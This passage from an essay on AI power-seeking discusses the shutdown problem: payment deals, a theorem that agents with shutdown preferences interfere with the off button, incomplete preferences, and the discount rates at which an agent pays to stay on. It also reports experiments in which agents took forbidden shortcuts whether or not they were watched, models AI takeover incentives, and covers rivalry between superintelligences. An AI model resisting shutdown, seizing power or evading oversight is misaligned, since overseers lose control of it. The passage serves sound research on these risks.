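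Payment can help where a promise alone wouldn't, because an agent can use what it receives now, whatever happens later. It also suits an agent that wants power as a means, as long as people can pay in something that serves its goal. But more ambitious agents would require larger payments, and an agent with limitless goals and no aversion to risk would turn down almost any deal that people could afford (see the middle column of the table). An agent that valued power for itself would want to be paid in power, which would defeat the purpose of paying it.

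Another approach is to give the agent no stake in whether it is shut down, so that promises about shutdown don't influence it. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who also worked on the study of risk-averse agents, proved a theorem that shows why this is hard. Under six assumptions, an agent with any preference about whether its off button is pressed will interfere. It will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what would happen without it, and will press the button itself if it prefers what would happen afterwards.

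One proposed solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it sometimes neither prefers one of two outcomes nor regards them as exactly equal. The shipowner might have no preference between hospitals and reefs, and still have none if someone offers to add a bench outside one of the hospitals. An agent with the same lack of preference between being switched off on Monday and on Friday would give up nothing to change the day. In principle, this works whatever motive the agent might otherwise have had for staying on.

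*The Veto Variable* cites a warning by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson that agents designed to accept shutdown could still have a reason to protect themselves from being permanently disabled during a temporary shutdown. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models worse at their work, and asks whether the danger justifies this.

He also compares the problem to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting until someone asks it to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. An agent might similarly prefer to continue its work until it is asked to stop, and then prefer to stop. The models in the shutdown test behaved roughly like this after the instructions became clear. It is uncertain whether an agent with much more at stake would do the same, since even an obedient dog may not drop food it wants badly enough.

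### Raising the price

If agents weigh power against its drawbacks, adding to the drawbacks should make them seek less of it. The simplest way to do that is to watch them and penalise them for taking what they shouldn't. Observation and warnings had no visible effect in the two experiments that tried them. Agents took 6 shortcuts when observed and 4 when not, and in *SysAdmin*, 15 tasks were flagged when agents were warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts, compared with 14 without the warning. The rates were too low to rule out a modest benefit, and neither experiment penalised the agents for what they took. An agent that never encounters the watcher may not treat a notice that someone is watching as a penalty.

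Restrictions can also backfire if they make the permitted route harder, because an agent that wants power as a means weighs that route's difficulty against the forbidden one's. The number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 when the official procedure stopped working. A developer who locks down every tool might therefore make an agent more likely to seek the tools it isn't supposed to have.

The loss needed to deter an agent from seeking power depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that decides whether to take control from people. Under some assumptions, the agent has an incentive to do so only if it cares enough about the future.

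Suppose an agent earns 1 a day and will be switched off after ten days, but can pay 20 now to stay on forever. If each day is worth 90 per cent as much to it as the day before, the extra time is worth about 3.5, so it accepts the shutdown. At 99 per cent, the extra time is worth about 90, so it pays. People would have to charge the more patient agent more than 90 to deter it. Developers could instead train agents to care less about the distant future, but those agents would also be worse at long projects.

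As in the earlier model, when actors must give up more to gain power, those whose taste for power fades cut back much more than those who want a reserve or have an all-or-nothing goal. Actors with either of those two motives hardly cut back until the whole project stops being worthwhile.

Competition between AI systems might discourage them from seeking more power, even if nobody is watching them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that rivalry could restrain superintelligent systems even if they are misaligned, greedy and stronger than people. Suppose one system takes 60 per cent of what the people under it produce, and a neighbouring system takes 30 per cent. If people can move, the first system will soon have nobody left to take from. Each system therefore has a reason to take less, even if it cares nothing for the people under it.

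People's ability to leave restrains only an agent that wants what they produce. An agent that can make everything it needs without them loses nothing when they go. An agent that enjoys ruling has a reason to keep its subjects, but it might find closing the border easier than lowering its demands. The systems could also agree to take 60 per cent everywhere.
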